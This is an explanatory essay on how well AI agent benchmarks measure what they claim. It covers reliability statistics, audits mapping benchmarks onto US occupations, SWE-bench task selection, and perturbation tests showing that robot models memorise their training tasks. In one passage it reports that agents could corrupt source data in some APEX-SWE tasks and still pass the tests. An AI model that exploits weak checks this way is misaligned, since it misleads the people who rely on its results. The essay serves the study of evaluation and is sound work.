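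The scaffold figures are imprecise. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, often the one they were built for. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well the model rankings from two scaffolds would agree, where 1 is perfect agreement. For Online-Mind2Web they got 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. Reliability can also be low because today's leading models perform similarly, which makes σ²(m) small. The same tasks might easily rank a more varied group of models.

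Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks helps much more than adding tasks to one. With the same total number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project that model-ranking reliability would rise from about 0.44 on a single benchmark to 0.75 across all nine. A rough calculation from their published estimates shows why. The variance among models that persists across benchmarks is about 0.61. Advantages specific to a benchmark, some of which also depend on the scaffold, add about 0.57, and model–scaffold matches that hold across benchmarks add 0.13. With one benchmark, one scaffold and a great many tasks, reliability is

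0.61 / (0.61 + 0.57 + 0.13) = 0.47.

With nine benchmarks, the 0.57 shrinks to 0.06 and reliability becomes

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.06 + 0.13) = 0.76.

A broad test can also be cheap. Running the whole battery costs more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144, with a projected reliability of 0.71. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because leaving out CORE-Bench Hard, which separates models best, lowered the pooled reliability more than leaving out any other benchmark.

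Hardy and colleagues then checked their pooled estimates against four held-out benchmarks, which test function calling, command-line work, software repair and customer service. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of models the same way and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The pooled estimates averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of the leaderboard scores. Each comparison involved 6 to 20 models, and the improvement was not statistically conclusive for any of the four benchmarks.

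The held-out benchmarks also resemble the nine in the battery, two of them very closely, so good agreement could reflect a general ability or just the similarity of the tasks. Hardy and colleagues treat the benchmarks as a sample of current agent evaluations, and say that generalizing to new tasks of that sort does not establish that a benchmark represents all real-world uses. All nine consist of computer tasks, so even a reliability of 1 would not show how the models would rank at controlling a household robot.

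### A reliable ranking can have unreliable levels

The discussion so far concerns how the agents rank. A hospital that requires an agent to complete 90% of its tasks needs a reliable score, which a reliable ranking does not guarantee. If an evaluator happens to draw an easy set of tasks, every agent's score rises and the ranking may stay the same, but some agents will pass a threshold they would have missed on a typical set.

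Generalizability theory handles this with a second coefficient, which counts differences in difficulty as error and is never higher than the ranking coefficient. For the California test it is only slightly lower, 0.70 instead of 0.73, because the five stations were about equally hard. Tasks in agent benchmarks vary far more in difficulty. When Hardy and colleagues split up the variance on the nine-benchmark leaderboard, differences in difficulty among tasks made up about 33% of it and differences among benchmarks another 26%, while consistent differences among models made up about 3%. Models' absolute scores were less reliable than their rankings on all nine benchmarks, and on several the reliability of the scores stayed near zero however many tasks they added. They advise against using these benchmarks to give models absolute scores.

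Conversely, a large test may measure each agent's success rate closely and still rank the agents badly, for example if ten agents all succeed at between 80% and 81% of tasks. Brennan notes that an investigator who cares about accurate individual scores may accept a low coefficient and look at the margin of error instead. On the California scale of 0 to 4, with one rater, three tasks would place a pupil's universe score within about one point either way, and twelve tasks within about half a point.

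The number of tasks needed to estimate an agent's score also depends on the domain. An evaluator who only wants the score on an existing benchmark may need few. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, tested ways of choosing a subset of benchmark tasks before running an agent. For one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, they chose 100 tasks spread across categories and came within 0.8 percentage points of the full score. That was a favourable case, since a random sample of 100 would miss by about three points on average. The choice of tasks can also change the score substantially. The agent failed about 27% of randomly chosen tasks, but 53% of those a language model had picked as difficult.

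### Seven types and a margin of 18 points

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how far repeated runs can improve an estimate of a level. They organize an evaluation into scenarios, such as retail or healthcare, tasks within each scenario, and runs of each task. If the evaluator draws M tasks from one scenario and runs each N times, the variance of the average success rate is

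(τ² + w/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and w is the average variance of a single run. More runs reduce only the part with w. An evaluator who ran the same M tasks forever would learn the agent's exact success rate on each and still have an error of τ²/M about the scenario as a whole.

More runs cannot correct the mix of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the work, the overall success rate is 35%. If the proportions were reversed, the rate would be 65%.

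The same reasoning applies one level up, to task types. Take a benchmark with seven types, as in ALFRED, and suppose that an agent's true success rates on them have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the seven are a random draw from the household chores that matter, the standard error of the average is at least

20 / √7 = 7.6 points.

A 95% interval is about 18 points either way. The multiplier is 2.45 instead of the usual 1.96 because seven values give only a rough estimate of the spread. An average of 70% would therefore be compatible with a true average anywhere from about 52% to 88% across all chore types. Testing a thousand instances of each type would not narrow the interval, because the extra instances only help to measure the same seven rates.

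The number of task types an evaluator needs depends on how much success rates vary between types. If their standard deviation is 20 points, it takes about 18 types to get the margin of error down to 10 points, and about 64 to get it down to 5. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, seven types already give a margin under 5. But a narrow benchmark gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the rates follow a bell curve, an estimate of 20 points from seven types is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 13 to 44.

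The same arithmetic shows how much a 134-task benchmark gains in precision by covering 67 task types instead of six. If the average success rate is 70% and rates vary across types with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 8.9 points with six types tested about 22 times each, and 4.3 points with 67 types tested twice each.

All these margins assume a random sample of task types, which ALFRED's seven are not. The 18 points therefore show how uncertain the conclusion would be if the types had been drawn at random, and are not a margin of error for ALFRED as a measure of housework. When designers pick the types by hand, the average score on those types may be more or less than 18 points from the domain's average, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

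### When 812 tasks count as 370

Tasks can also come in families too small to be called types. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code-sharing platform. The researchers wrote the tasks from 241 templates, which are instructions with blanks. In one template, the agent must create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, and each pair of sites gives a different task. Each template produced between three and four tasks on average.

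An agent that can do one version can often do the others, so each extra version adds less information than an unrelated task would. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They correct for it with the design effect,

1 + (k − 1)r,

where k is the number of tasks per template and r is the correlation between an agent's results on two tasks from the same template. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of unrelated tasks that would carry as much information. For WebArena, k is 812/241, or about 3.4. If r is 0.5, the design effect is about 2.2, and the 812 tasks count for about 370. If r were 0, all 812 would count in full, and if r were 1, only the 241 templates would.

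The best agent that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023, built on GPT-4, completed 14.4% of the tasks. Treating the tasks as unrelated gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points. Correcting for an r of 0.5 widens the margin by almost half, to 3.6 points.

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and r will differ between agents. Of the 61 templates on which Zhou and colleagues' agents had some success, GPT-4 completed every version of only four. Versions of the same template can differ in difficulty. Copying one named code repository, for example, is much easier than copying every repository that belongs to Facebook. Such uneven results lower r, but templates on which an agent fails every version raise it, because r also reflects agreement in failure.

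Evaluators can account for tasks that share a template when they report results or design a test. *WebArena Verified*, an audit of all 812 WebArena tasks, reports template-level averages with 95% confidence intervals. To measure human performance, Zhou and colleagues gave five graduate students one task from each of 170 templates, which avoids repeating a template.

The design effect matters even more when a benchmark has a few large families. For the agent with a 70% average and a 20-point spread between types, the correlation between two tasks of the same type is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19. That is smaller than the value assumed for WebArena, but ALFRED has nearly 3,700 instructions per type, so the design effect is about 700. All 25,743 instructions together therefore provide as much information about household chores in general as 37 unrelated ones would.

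Like the margin for seven types, these corrections assume that the families are a random sample. Zhou and colleagues chose WebArena's four main kinds of website after studying about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. Allowing for shared templates gives a more accurate margin of error for tasks on sites like those, but it doesn't extend the result to tasks that WebArena's sites don't support, such as filing a tax return online.

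## Audits of what agent benchmarks contain

An auditor starts with a map of the target domain, assigns each benchmark task to one or more places on it, and compares the distribution of tasks with the domain itself. This is more systematic than looking for gaps by reading a benchmark's contents. The list of WebArena's websites shows that no task involves filing a tax return, but reading such lists doesn't work well for dozens of benchmarks, and it reveals only the gaps a reader happens to think of.

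Paid work, unlike housework, has an agreed catalogue of tasks. O*NET, a US government database, describes about a thousand occupations, the tasks in each, and more general activities that recur across them, such as getting information. It covers only existing jobs, so Loevinger's objection that nobody can list all possible tests still applies, but it is a reasonable sampling frame for claims about today's office work.

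### 43 benchmarks on a map of American work

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) maps 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, against all 1,016 US occupations. It includes a benchmark if agents act in an interactive environment and at least some of the tasks correspond to real work.

Wang and colleagues drew two taxonomies from O*NET. One sorts work by field, into 23 job families such as legal occupations, then into occupations and their tasks. The other sorts work by what the worker does. It has four broad categories, which are taking in information, mental processes, interacting with others, and work output. These divide into 41 activities, which they call skills.

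GPT-5, a language model, classified each task from its instructions and the full list of categories, choosing every category that applied. To save money, the researchers sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added little coverage. That left 10,288 tasks. The model placed 91.2% of them on the map of fields and 95.5% on the map of activities.

Two people then checked 90 tasks, and their agreement with the model was 90.9% for fields and 89.3% for activities. The paper's appendix describes a check of 20 tasks per benchmark, in which three graduate students' judgements matched the model's 92% and 93% of the time. The students were grading answers they could see, which probably produces more agreement than classifying the tasks from scratch. Wang and colleagues also reshuffled the sampled tasks 500 times and found that their stopping rule gave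 stable results. But reshuffling the 300 tasks they took from WorkArena, a benchmark of office software, can't reveal a rare kind of task among the 16,533 they left out.

Together the benchmarks touched 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 general activities (85.4%). The share of activities is higher because a task from a single job family can involve several of them.

The tasks fall overwhelmingly in the computer and mathematical job family, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management has 1.4% of the classified examples, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and legal work 0.3%. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work, 71% of architecture and engineering, and 70% of legal work is digital, so the need for physical work doesn't explain these low shares.

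Getting information and working with computers dominate the other map. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the activities' small shares of employment, 3.1% and 2.4%. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because an even split among 41 activities would give each about 2.4%. These two are ordinary parts of working life that fill a great many benchmark tasks. The clearer gap is in interacting with others, which few benchmarks test even though most jobs require it.

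The percentages also depend on the sampling. Three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) contain about two thirds of the 72,342 tasks but supplied only 14% of those classified. Limiting them was sensible, since many of their tasks are near-duplicates, but the 0.3% for legal work therefore describes the sample and not the full set. The figures also don't weight benchmarks by how often people quote their scores. If buyers mostly see programming scores, the evidence they see covers a narrower range of work than the audit suggests.

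Wang and colleagues excluded one-step tests, which they say are plentiful in many fields with few agent tasks. They also excluded the many robot benchmarks that test movements such as grasping and pushing, because these don't correspond to any occupational task. They found only two suitable benchmarks of physical work, so the audit shows little about robots.

### One task is enough to count

A job family counts as covered if even one task involves it. Legal work, with roughly 60 examples across 43 benchmarks, therefore adds as much to the 56.5% as computing does. The audit also includes 50 household activities from a robot benchmark. These alone cover nine of the 23 job families, but doing all 50 would not show that a robot could work in nine fields.

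A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence from one task is. Suppose an evaluator draws n tasks at random from a job family and an agent completes them all. The lowest success rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the p for which

pⁿ = 0.05.

With one task, p is 5%; with ten, 74%; and with 60, about 95%. An agent that succeeds on one task in a field could therefore still fail at nearly everything else in it.

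The totals also pool all 43 benchmarks, but a reader usually has scores from only one or a few. Converting the published percentages to counts gives the following.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families touched (of 23) | Activities touched (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (professional work) | 220 | 11 | 24 |
| WebArena (websites) | 812 | 9 | 18 |
| GAIA (questions that require several tools) | 466 | 11 | 11 |
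| SWE-bench (software repair) | 2,294 | 3 | 7 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 12,251 | 2 | 5 |
| All 43 | 72,342 | 13 | 35 |

WebShop has more than 50 times as many tasks as GDPval and touches about a fifth as many activities.

Coverage looks lower when it is measured in more detail. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark of business knowledge, reports how many of each occupation's relevant activities its questions reach, including 1 of 11 for survey researchers and 2 of 10 for economists. Both occupations would count as covered under the looser rule.

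Coverage figures also depend on how an auditor assigns tasks to activities, and they are hard to interpret without knowing the rule used. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, sorted 452 public benchmarks into the same 41 activities and found none for physical and managerial activities. Hudson used ten times as many benchmarks as Wang and colleagues, though many of them are not agent tests. But Hudson assigned each benchmark as a whole, by what it mainly measures, while a task-by-task method also counts every incidental activity.

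Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, object to audits that treat a task as a single unit, because even a correctly classified task may test only part of what the job requires. In one task from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, the agent must upload the rows of a user list to a storage service. Six tests confirm that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the rows with the original list. Hua and colleagues examined all 25 public tasks in that part of the benchmark and found 13 in which an agent could alter the source data and still pass. An audit would record these tasks as covering record-keeping, although their tests don't check whether the records are correct.

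### How checking shapes a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of software agents, is narrow, though no one intended it to be. In each of its 500 tasks, an agent receives a real project's code and a description of a problem, and tests check whether the agent's change solves it. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that all the tasks come from 12 Python projects. Nearly half come from Django, a framework for building websites. The five largest projects supply over 80% of the tasks, and the five smallest about 8%.

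If an agent's success rate varies between projects with variance τ², and w is each project's share of the tasks, then the overall score has a variance from this source of

τ²(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₂²).

Twelve projects of equal size would give τ²/12. Django's share is nearly one half, so the squared shares add up to about a quarter, most of it from Django, and the result is about τ²/4. As a sample of software projects, the 12 are therefore equivalent to about four of equal size.

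The work is also fairly uniform. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, new features 9% and reorganizations of existing code 4%. The developers who reviewed the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Those estimates may be low, because when engineers tried four of the fixes estimated at less than 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But the changes are small. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, examined a sample in which the human fix altered about 17 lines of code on average.

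Brand and Denain trace much of this to how the benchmark's makers selected tasks. The makers kept only changes that a project had accepted and that also modified its tests, because the benchmark uses those tests to check whether a solution works. That rule favours small, isolated bugs. Reviewers then removed issues with vague descriptions or unfair tests, which eliminated more than two thirds of the candidates. In Kane's terms, both filters strengthened the scoring link but weakened extrapolation, since engineers often face vague requests that no existing test covers.

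The benchmark has since lost favour for other reasons. Epoch AI, which published the 2025 review, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one reason, meaning that models may have seen the tasks in training, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks and draws on both public and private projects, but according to OpenAI it still takes tasks from a project's history of changes and grades them with tests. Its tasks must therefore pass much the same kind of filter.

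Benchmarks well beyond software repair also favor tasks that are easy to check. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional tasks, observes that benchmarks such as WebArena can cover only what their environments contain and what they can verify afterwards. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) proposes ways to widen the range of tool sequences that benchmarks cover, but it still counts a task as valid only if software can check the result. Wang and colleagues attribute the concentration on computing largely to "methodological convenience", because programming tasks are easy to state and verify.

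Developers also find checkable tasks convenient for training, so agents have probably had the most practice on the kinds of work that benchmarks overrepresent. This is another reason to expect them to do worse on untested tasks, though how much worse has to be measured.

### How benchmark designers say they choose tasks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how benchmarks are designed. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 that introduced language-model benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks test single answers rather than agents, but their designers also had to choose which tasks to include.

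In 78.2% of the papers, the designers defined the ability they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested because the term had several competing definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of the papers therefore gave a widely accepted definition. Most papers treated the ability as a combination of skills. For example, "agentic capabilities" included recognizing what a user wants and producing output in a set format.

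Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random selection, and 7.0% used it exclusively. More than half used some targeted selection, in which designers define a space of tasks and pick from it deliberately. Designers relied entirely on readily available data for 12.3% of the benchmarks, and partly for another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark that borrows its questions provides little evidence of how well a model handles problems with larger numbers.

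Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used at least some invented tasks. Designers scored 81.3% of the benchmarks at least partly by exact match with a stored answer, which also suggests that they chose tasks that were easy to check. Of the papers, 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so differences of a few points mean little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, including some of the most widely quoted. Better coding is still very unlikely to turn 7.0% into a majority.

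### Starting from a list

A few designers have listed what people do, or want done, before building their tests. For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 2,090 activities from surveys of how people spend their time and from WikiHow, a website of practical guides. They asked 1,461 people in the United States which activities they would want a robot to do for them, and collected 50 ratings of each on a ten-point scale. Scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked near the top and playing games near the bottom. The benchmark contains the 909 highest-rated activities and 91 from an earlier version, whose activities researchers had picked themselves.

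Li and colleagues then built a simulator for the activities on the list, whereas ALFRED's seven task types had to work in an existing one. More than half of the activities need liquids, cloth or other materials that change shape, and Habitat 2.0, an earlier simulator, could support only 23% of the 1,000 activities. An agent can fold a towel in the new simulator but not in ALFRED.

The list leaves out activities that appear in neither the time-use surveys nor WikiHow. The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online piecework, and people who need help with dressing or eating might rank the activities differently. The preference scores also don't measure how often a chore comes up.

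A score reported under the benchmark's name may also cover far fewer activities than it defines. Li and colleagues tested learning methods on only several of the 1,000 activities, and the version that Wang and colleagues audited had 50 tasks.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to professional work. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, it selects the occupations that earn the most in total wages from those in which at least 60% of tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, are digital. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on work they had done, and matched them to O*NET's task lists. The audit covers the 220 of these 1,320 tasks that are public.

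The rule excludes smaller sectors, manual trades, and office jobs with a low total wage bill. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that, within the 44 occupations, the tasks include no physical work, proprietary software or communication between people, and avoid work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. Each task is fully specified, so the agent never has to find out what a client wants. An agent's GDPval score on accounting tasks thus covers the documents an accountant produces, but not the phone calls that determine what goes in them.

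Both designs rank a list and take the top of it, which survey statisticians call cut-off sampling. The sample is not random, so results do not extend statistically to items below the cut. But the cut is known, so a reader can estimate m, the share of the domain outside the vocabulary. For BEHAVIOR-1K, m is about 0.52 if the domain is all 2,090 activities with equal weight. It is much smaller if the domain is only the chores people most want a robot to do.

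### If programming carries over to other jobs

Gaps in a benchmark's coverage matter less if one skill is useful in many fields. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that software can do tasks in a wide variety of fields, so progress in programming could speed up other kinds of work too. For example, a short program could reconcile two sets of accounts for a financial analyst. An audit sorts tasks by subject, but tasks in different subjects may draw on the same ability. The subject is also sometimes unclear, as with "build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or to computing.

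The objection is strongest for jobs that consist of transforming data and whose correct results can be specified in advance. It is much weaker for management or law, where Wang and colleagues point to ambiguous objectives and results that can be verified only much later. The hard part of a manager's job is often deciding which of two vague goals matters more, and programming tasks selected for clear descriptions and quick tests give no evidence about whether an agent can do this.

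Some results in the same study suggest that skills carry over unevenly. Wang and colleagues divided records of agents' attempts into steps and compared success across kinds of activity. Agents did best at mental processes and at producing output, and struggled to find information or coordinate with others. The agents differed between benchmarks, so the comparison is rough. But finding information is one of the two activities that benchmarks test most, so agents are not necessarily good at the activities that benchmarks cover heavily.

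Light coverage of a task does not imply that agents are bad at it. An audit can estimate m, but not q, the success rate on the missing tasks. An agent may draft contracts well even though almost no agent benchmark includes that task, because its language model has learned from a great deal of legal writing. In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues gave models work from 44 occupations, and experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's on 47.6% of the tasks. Counting the tasks in existing benchmarks could not have produced that figure.

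## Experiments that change the tasks given to robots

An audit can list the tasks that a benchmark leaves out, but researchers have to run an agent on those tasks to learn how well it performs. In robotics, they usually take an existing benchmark, change one thing about its tasks and run the same robot again.

Such a test might uncover an agent's reliance on ready-made plans, as in the early household agent FILM. Min, Chaplot and colleagues built FILM (2021) for ALFRED, whose instructions each describe one of seven types of chore. FILM first classified each instruction by type. Further classifiers identified details such as the object and its destination, and FILM put these into a ready-made template for that type of chore. For an instruction to heat a potato and put it on the counter, the template supplied the order of steps: fetch the potato, put it in the microwave, switch the microwave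 on and off, take the potato out, and carry it to the counter.

FILM can rely on templates because the task vocabulary is closed. Every test instruction belongs to one of seven types, so the classifier always has a correct answer available, and the agent never has to work out an order of steps. If someone asked FILM to fold a towel, it could only choose one of the seven templates, none of which involves folding. FILM still had to explore an unfamiliar room and find objects such as a potato, so its score reflected real skill, but the score gave no evidence that FILM could plan a new kind of chore.

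FILM uses handwritten templates, which anyone can read. Newer robots learn from examples, and researchers can't inspect a trained network for a list of the tasks it has memorized. Instead, they look for memorization with perturbation tests, which rerun a benchmark with one aspect of its tasks changed.

### Forty tasks, all practised beforehand

Most of these tests concern vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that map camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. VLA developers usually report results on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a one-armed robot. Bo Liu and colleagues released LIBERO in 2023 to study how robots transfer knowledge between tasks. Most papers use only 40 of the tasks, grouped into four suites of ten called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. LIBERO includes 50 human demonstrations of each task, which a VLA learns to imitate. An evaluator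 then runs the VLA 50 times on each of the 40 tasks, for a total of 2,000 attempts.

The 40 tasks contain few kinds of goal. In every Spatial task, the robot picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate, and only the bowl's starting place differs. In every Object task, it puts one grocery item in a basket. Most Long tasks combine two jobs, such as putting two items in the basket. Across all four suites, 37 tasks involve putting something somewhere. The other three are opening a drawer, pushing a plate and turning on a stove.

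The test tasks are also the training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, describe a task by five things (they are not the team behind WebArena):

(ℓ, O, E, p₀, G).

Each task is defined by an instruction, the objects, the surroundings, the range of starting positions (p₀) and a success check. Only the starting positions change between training and testing, and a person can hardly see the difference. A robot that had memorized 40 movements, and could make small corrections to each, might therefore score close to 100%. Of the 21 vision-language-action models (VLAs) that Zhou and colleagues list, six averaged 96% or more.

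### Moved objects and new goals

Zhou and colleagues altered the 40 tasks in five ways. They tested three VLAs: the open-source OpenVLA, and π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence. The percentages below are averages over the four suites.

| Change to the task | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 92 | 97 |
| Objects have another colour, texture or size | 93 | 91 | 96 |
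| Instruction uses other words | 97 | 91 | 96 |
| Surroundings differ | 68 | 39 | 53 |
| Objects start in other positions | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Robot gets a different task | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The paper's summary states that performance collapses to 0.0%, which is true of OpenVLA and π0 in the last two rows and nearly true of π0.5 in the last one. The claim is plainly false for new colours and new wording. Results with changed surroundings fall in between and depend heavily on the suite. OpenVLA, for instance, still succeeded 98% of the time on Goal tasks but never on Object tasks.

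In the last row, a typical change of task is from "pick up the bottle" to "pick up the bowl", and every object and action appears somewhere in the training data. Many of the changed tasks are therefore new instances of a type the robot has practised, like heating a mug after heating a potato. A high LIBERO score is not good evidence that a robot can do unpractised instances of a familiar type of task, let alone new types.

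Further trials suggest that the good results for colour and wording are not signs of understanding. When Zhou and colleagues took the target object away, the robot made almost the same movement and grasped at where the object had been. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it put the salad dressing in the basket as usual. When they swapped the dressing for alphabet soup and still asked for dressing, it went for the soup. The robot seems to have ignored its instructions, which would explain why it coped when they were reworded.

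In another trial, a VLA could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when asked to do one and then the other. Instead, it repeated movements resembling those from its training. FILM would need a new template for such a combination, and the VLA apparently had no better way to handle it. Zhou and colleagues present these trials as illustrated cases, without success counts, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

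The 21% for π0.5 with moved objects is an average of very uneven results. In the Goal suite, it succeeded at least 88% of the time on four tasks and never on the other six. On those four, it may have located the objects in their new positions, or the movement it had practised may still have worked. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, while π0.5 still had some success up to 0.4.

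Later results on other VLAs follow the same pattern. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) compared five VLAs in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, and all did much better with restyled objects and reworded instructions than with moved objects and new tasks. They note that a VLA can pass the first two tests by replaying nearly the same movement. Their own model, which forms an internal plan before it acts, reached 39% with moved objects and 37% on new tasks. Both scores are large gains over zero but still far below what VLAs score on the original tasks.

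### A second test, with scores near 80%

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) introduced another altered version of LIBERO, and recent VLAs do much better on it. It has 10,030 variants of the same 40 tasks, covering seven kinds of change. *DIVA* (2026), which uses this test, describes what each kind alters. It also follows the official rule that a VLA may train only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, so that the changes are new to it at test time.

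*Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) and *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both report results for each kind. The *RoboSeed* results are for a version of a VLA called ABot-M0. On standard LIBERO, Libra-VLA scores 97.2% and ABot-M0 scores 96.8%.

| Kind of change | What differs | Variants | Libra-VLA | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Brightness, direction, colour or shadows | 1,142 | 97.9% | 94.9% |
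| Background | Textures of the scene and surfaces | 1,076 | 93.4% | 94.1% |
| Instruction | Wording | 1,537 | 92.7% | 83.9% |
| Sensor noise | Quality of the camera image | 1,601 | 86.3% | 90.2% |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a displaced target | 1,525 | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Camera | Position, angle or field of view | 1,599 | 68.9% | 65.7% |
| Robot | Starting pose of the arm | 1,550 | 48.8% | 60.8% |
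| All | | 10,030 | 79.5% | 80.0% |

One test can produce scores near 80% and the other scores near zero because they change different things. None of the seven kinds of change gives the robot a new goal, and the practised movement is still correct under the first four. Scores are lowest when the robot has to move or interpret its images differently, for example because its arm starts in another pose or the camera has shifted. The layout category includes displaced targets, which seems similar to the change under which OpenVLA and π0 failed, but some of its variants only add objects, and a displaced target may not have moved far.

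VLAs' scores can also drop sharply on LIBERO-Plus. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, OpenVLA scored 15.6% overall and 0.8% when the camera moved, while a later version, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 69.6% overall. Tolerance of new lighting and viewpoints, which is local generalization on Chollet's scale, has clearly improved since the first VLAs.

As in ALFWorld, the designers also chose how much each type of variation counts toward the total. Doubling the number of lighting variants would raise both totals in the table, and new goals don't count toward either.

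Wei and colleagues also trained Libra-VLA on examples of the changes. Its total rose by less than three points, to 82.3%. Success with a moved camera increased from 68.9% to 94.5%, but the training apparently reduced success with reworded instructions, from 92.7% to 83.2%, and with a new starting pose, from 48.8% to 41.8%.

### Memory and recovery

Most VLAs score about 97% on LIBERO, the standard benchmark, which leaves little room to measure improvement. *PREM* (Huang, Zhang and Xie, 2026) added a visual memory to π0.5. The model's success rate on LIBERO rose by only 1.8 points, from 96.9% to 98.7%, but when objects were moved in LIBERO-PRO, it rose by 17.4 points, from 25.7% to 43.1%.

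The difference was far larger on a separate set of five tasks in which the robot has to remember something it can no longer see, such as where an object used to be. The original π0.5 succeeded 14.4% of the time on these tasks, and the version with memory succeeded 83.8% of the time. The original acts only on its current camera images and can still score 97% on LIBERO, so the LIBERO tasks must need very little memory. Their scores are therefore poor evidence about tasks that need more.

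LIBERO also starts every attempt from a tidy scene. In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead started robots in situations where something had already gone wrong. They ran several models on LIBERO, recorded the failures, and turned them into 2,178 starting points. In the easiest cases, the robot only has to repeat a missed grasp. In harder ones, it has to adjust its grip, put back a displaced object, or clear away something that now blocks the task.

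All six models lost more than half their success rate when they had to recover. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, fell from between 94% and 98% on the ordinary suites to between 16% and 33% in recovery. On LIBERO's 100-task suite, no model succeeded when it first had to clear an obstruction. Rankings also changed. Wan2-Policy led GR00T N1.5 by 14.4 points on the ordinary version of that suite but trailed it by 5 points in recovery.

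The low scores suggest that VLAs trained to imitate successful demonstrations learn little about what to do after a mistake. They don't estimate how often a robot will fail overall, because these starting points all come from attempts that had already failed and are harder than a typical moment in a robot's work.

### A ranking that reverses on new tasks

The perturbation tests so far mostly compare a robot with itself. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) compares π0.5 with a very different system, built on Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter language model that also accepts images. The model looks at the camera images, reasons in words, and writes how the robot's gripper should move next. Ordinary software turns this into joint angles, the robot moves, and the model receives new images.

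The model never saw a demonstration. Tang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation, which makes behaviour that leads to success more likely. The model attempts each task eight times from the same starting position. An attempt earns a reward R of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The strength with which attempt i then changes the model is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R + ε),

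where the mean and standard deviation cover the eight attempts, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight succeed, the training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

On LIBERO, this raised the model's success rate from 1.6% to 74.4%. Only one of the 21 VLAs that Zhou and colleagues listed scored lower. How the model compares with π0.5 changes when the robots are given different tasks.

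| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus, all seven kinds | 85.7% | 62.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO: reworded instruction | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| LIBERO-PRO: restyled objects | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO: moved objects | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| LIBERO-PRO: new task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

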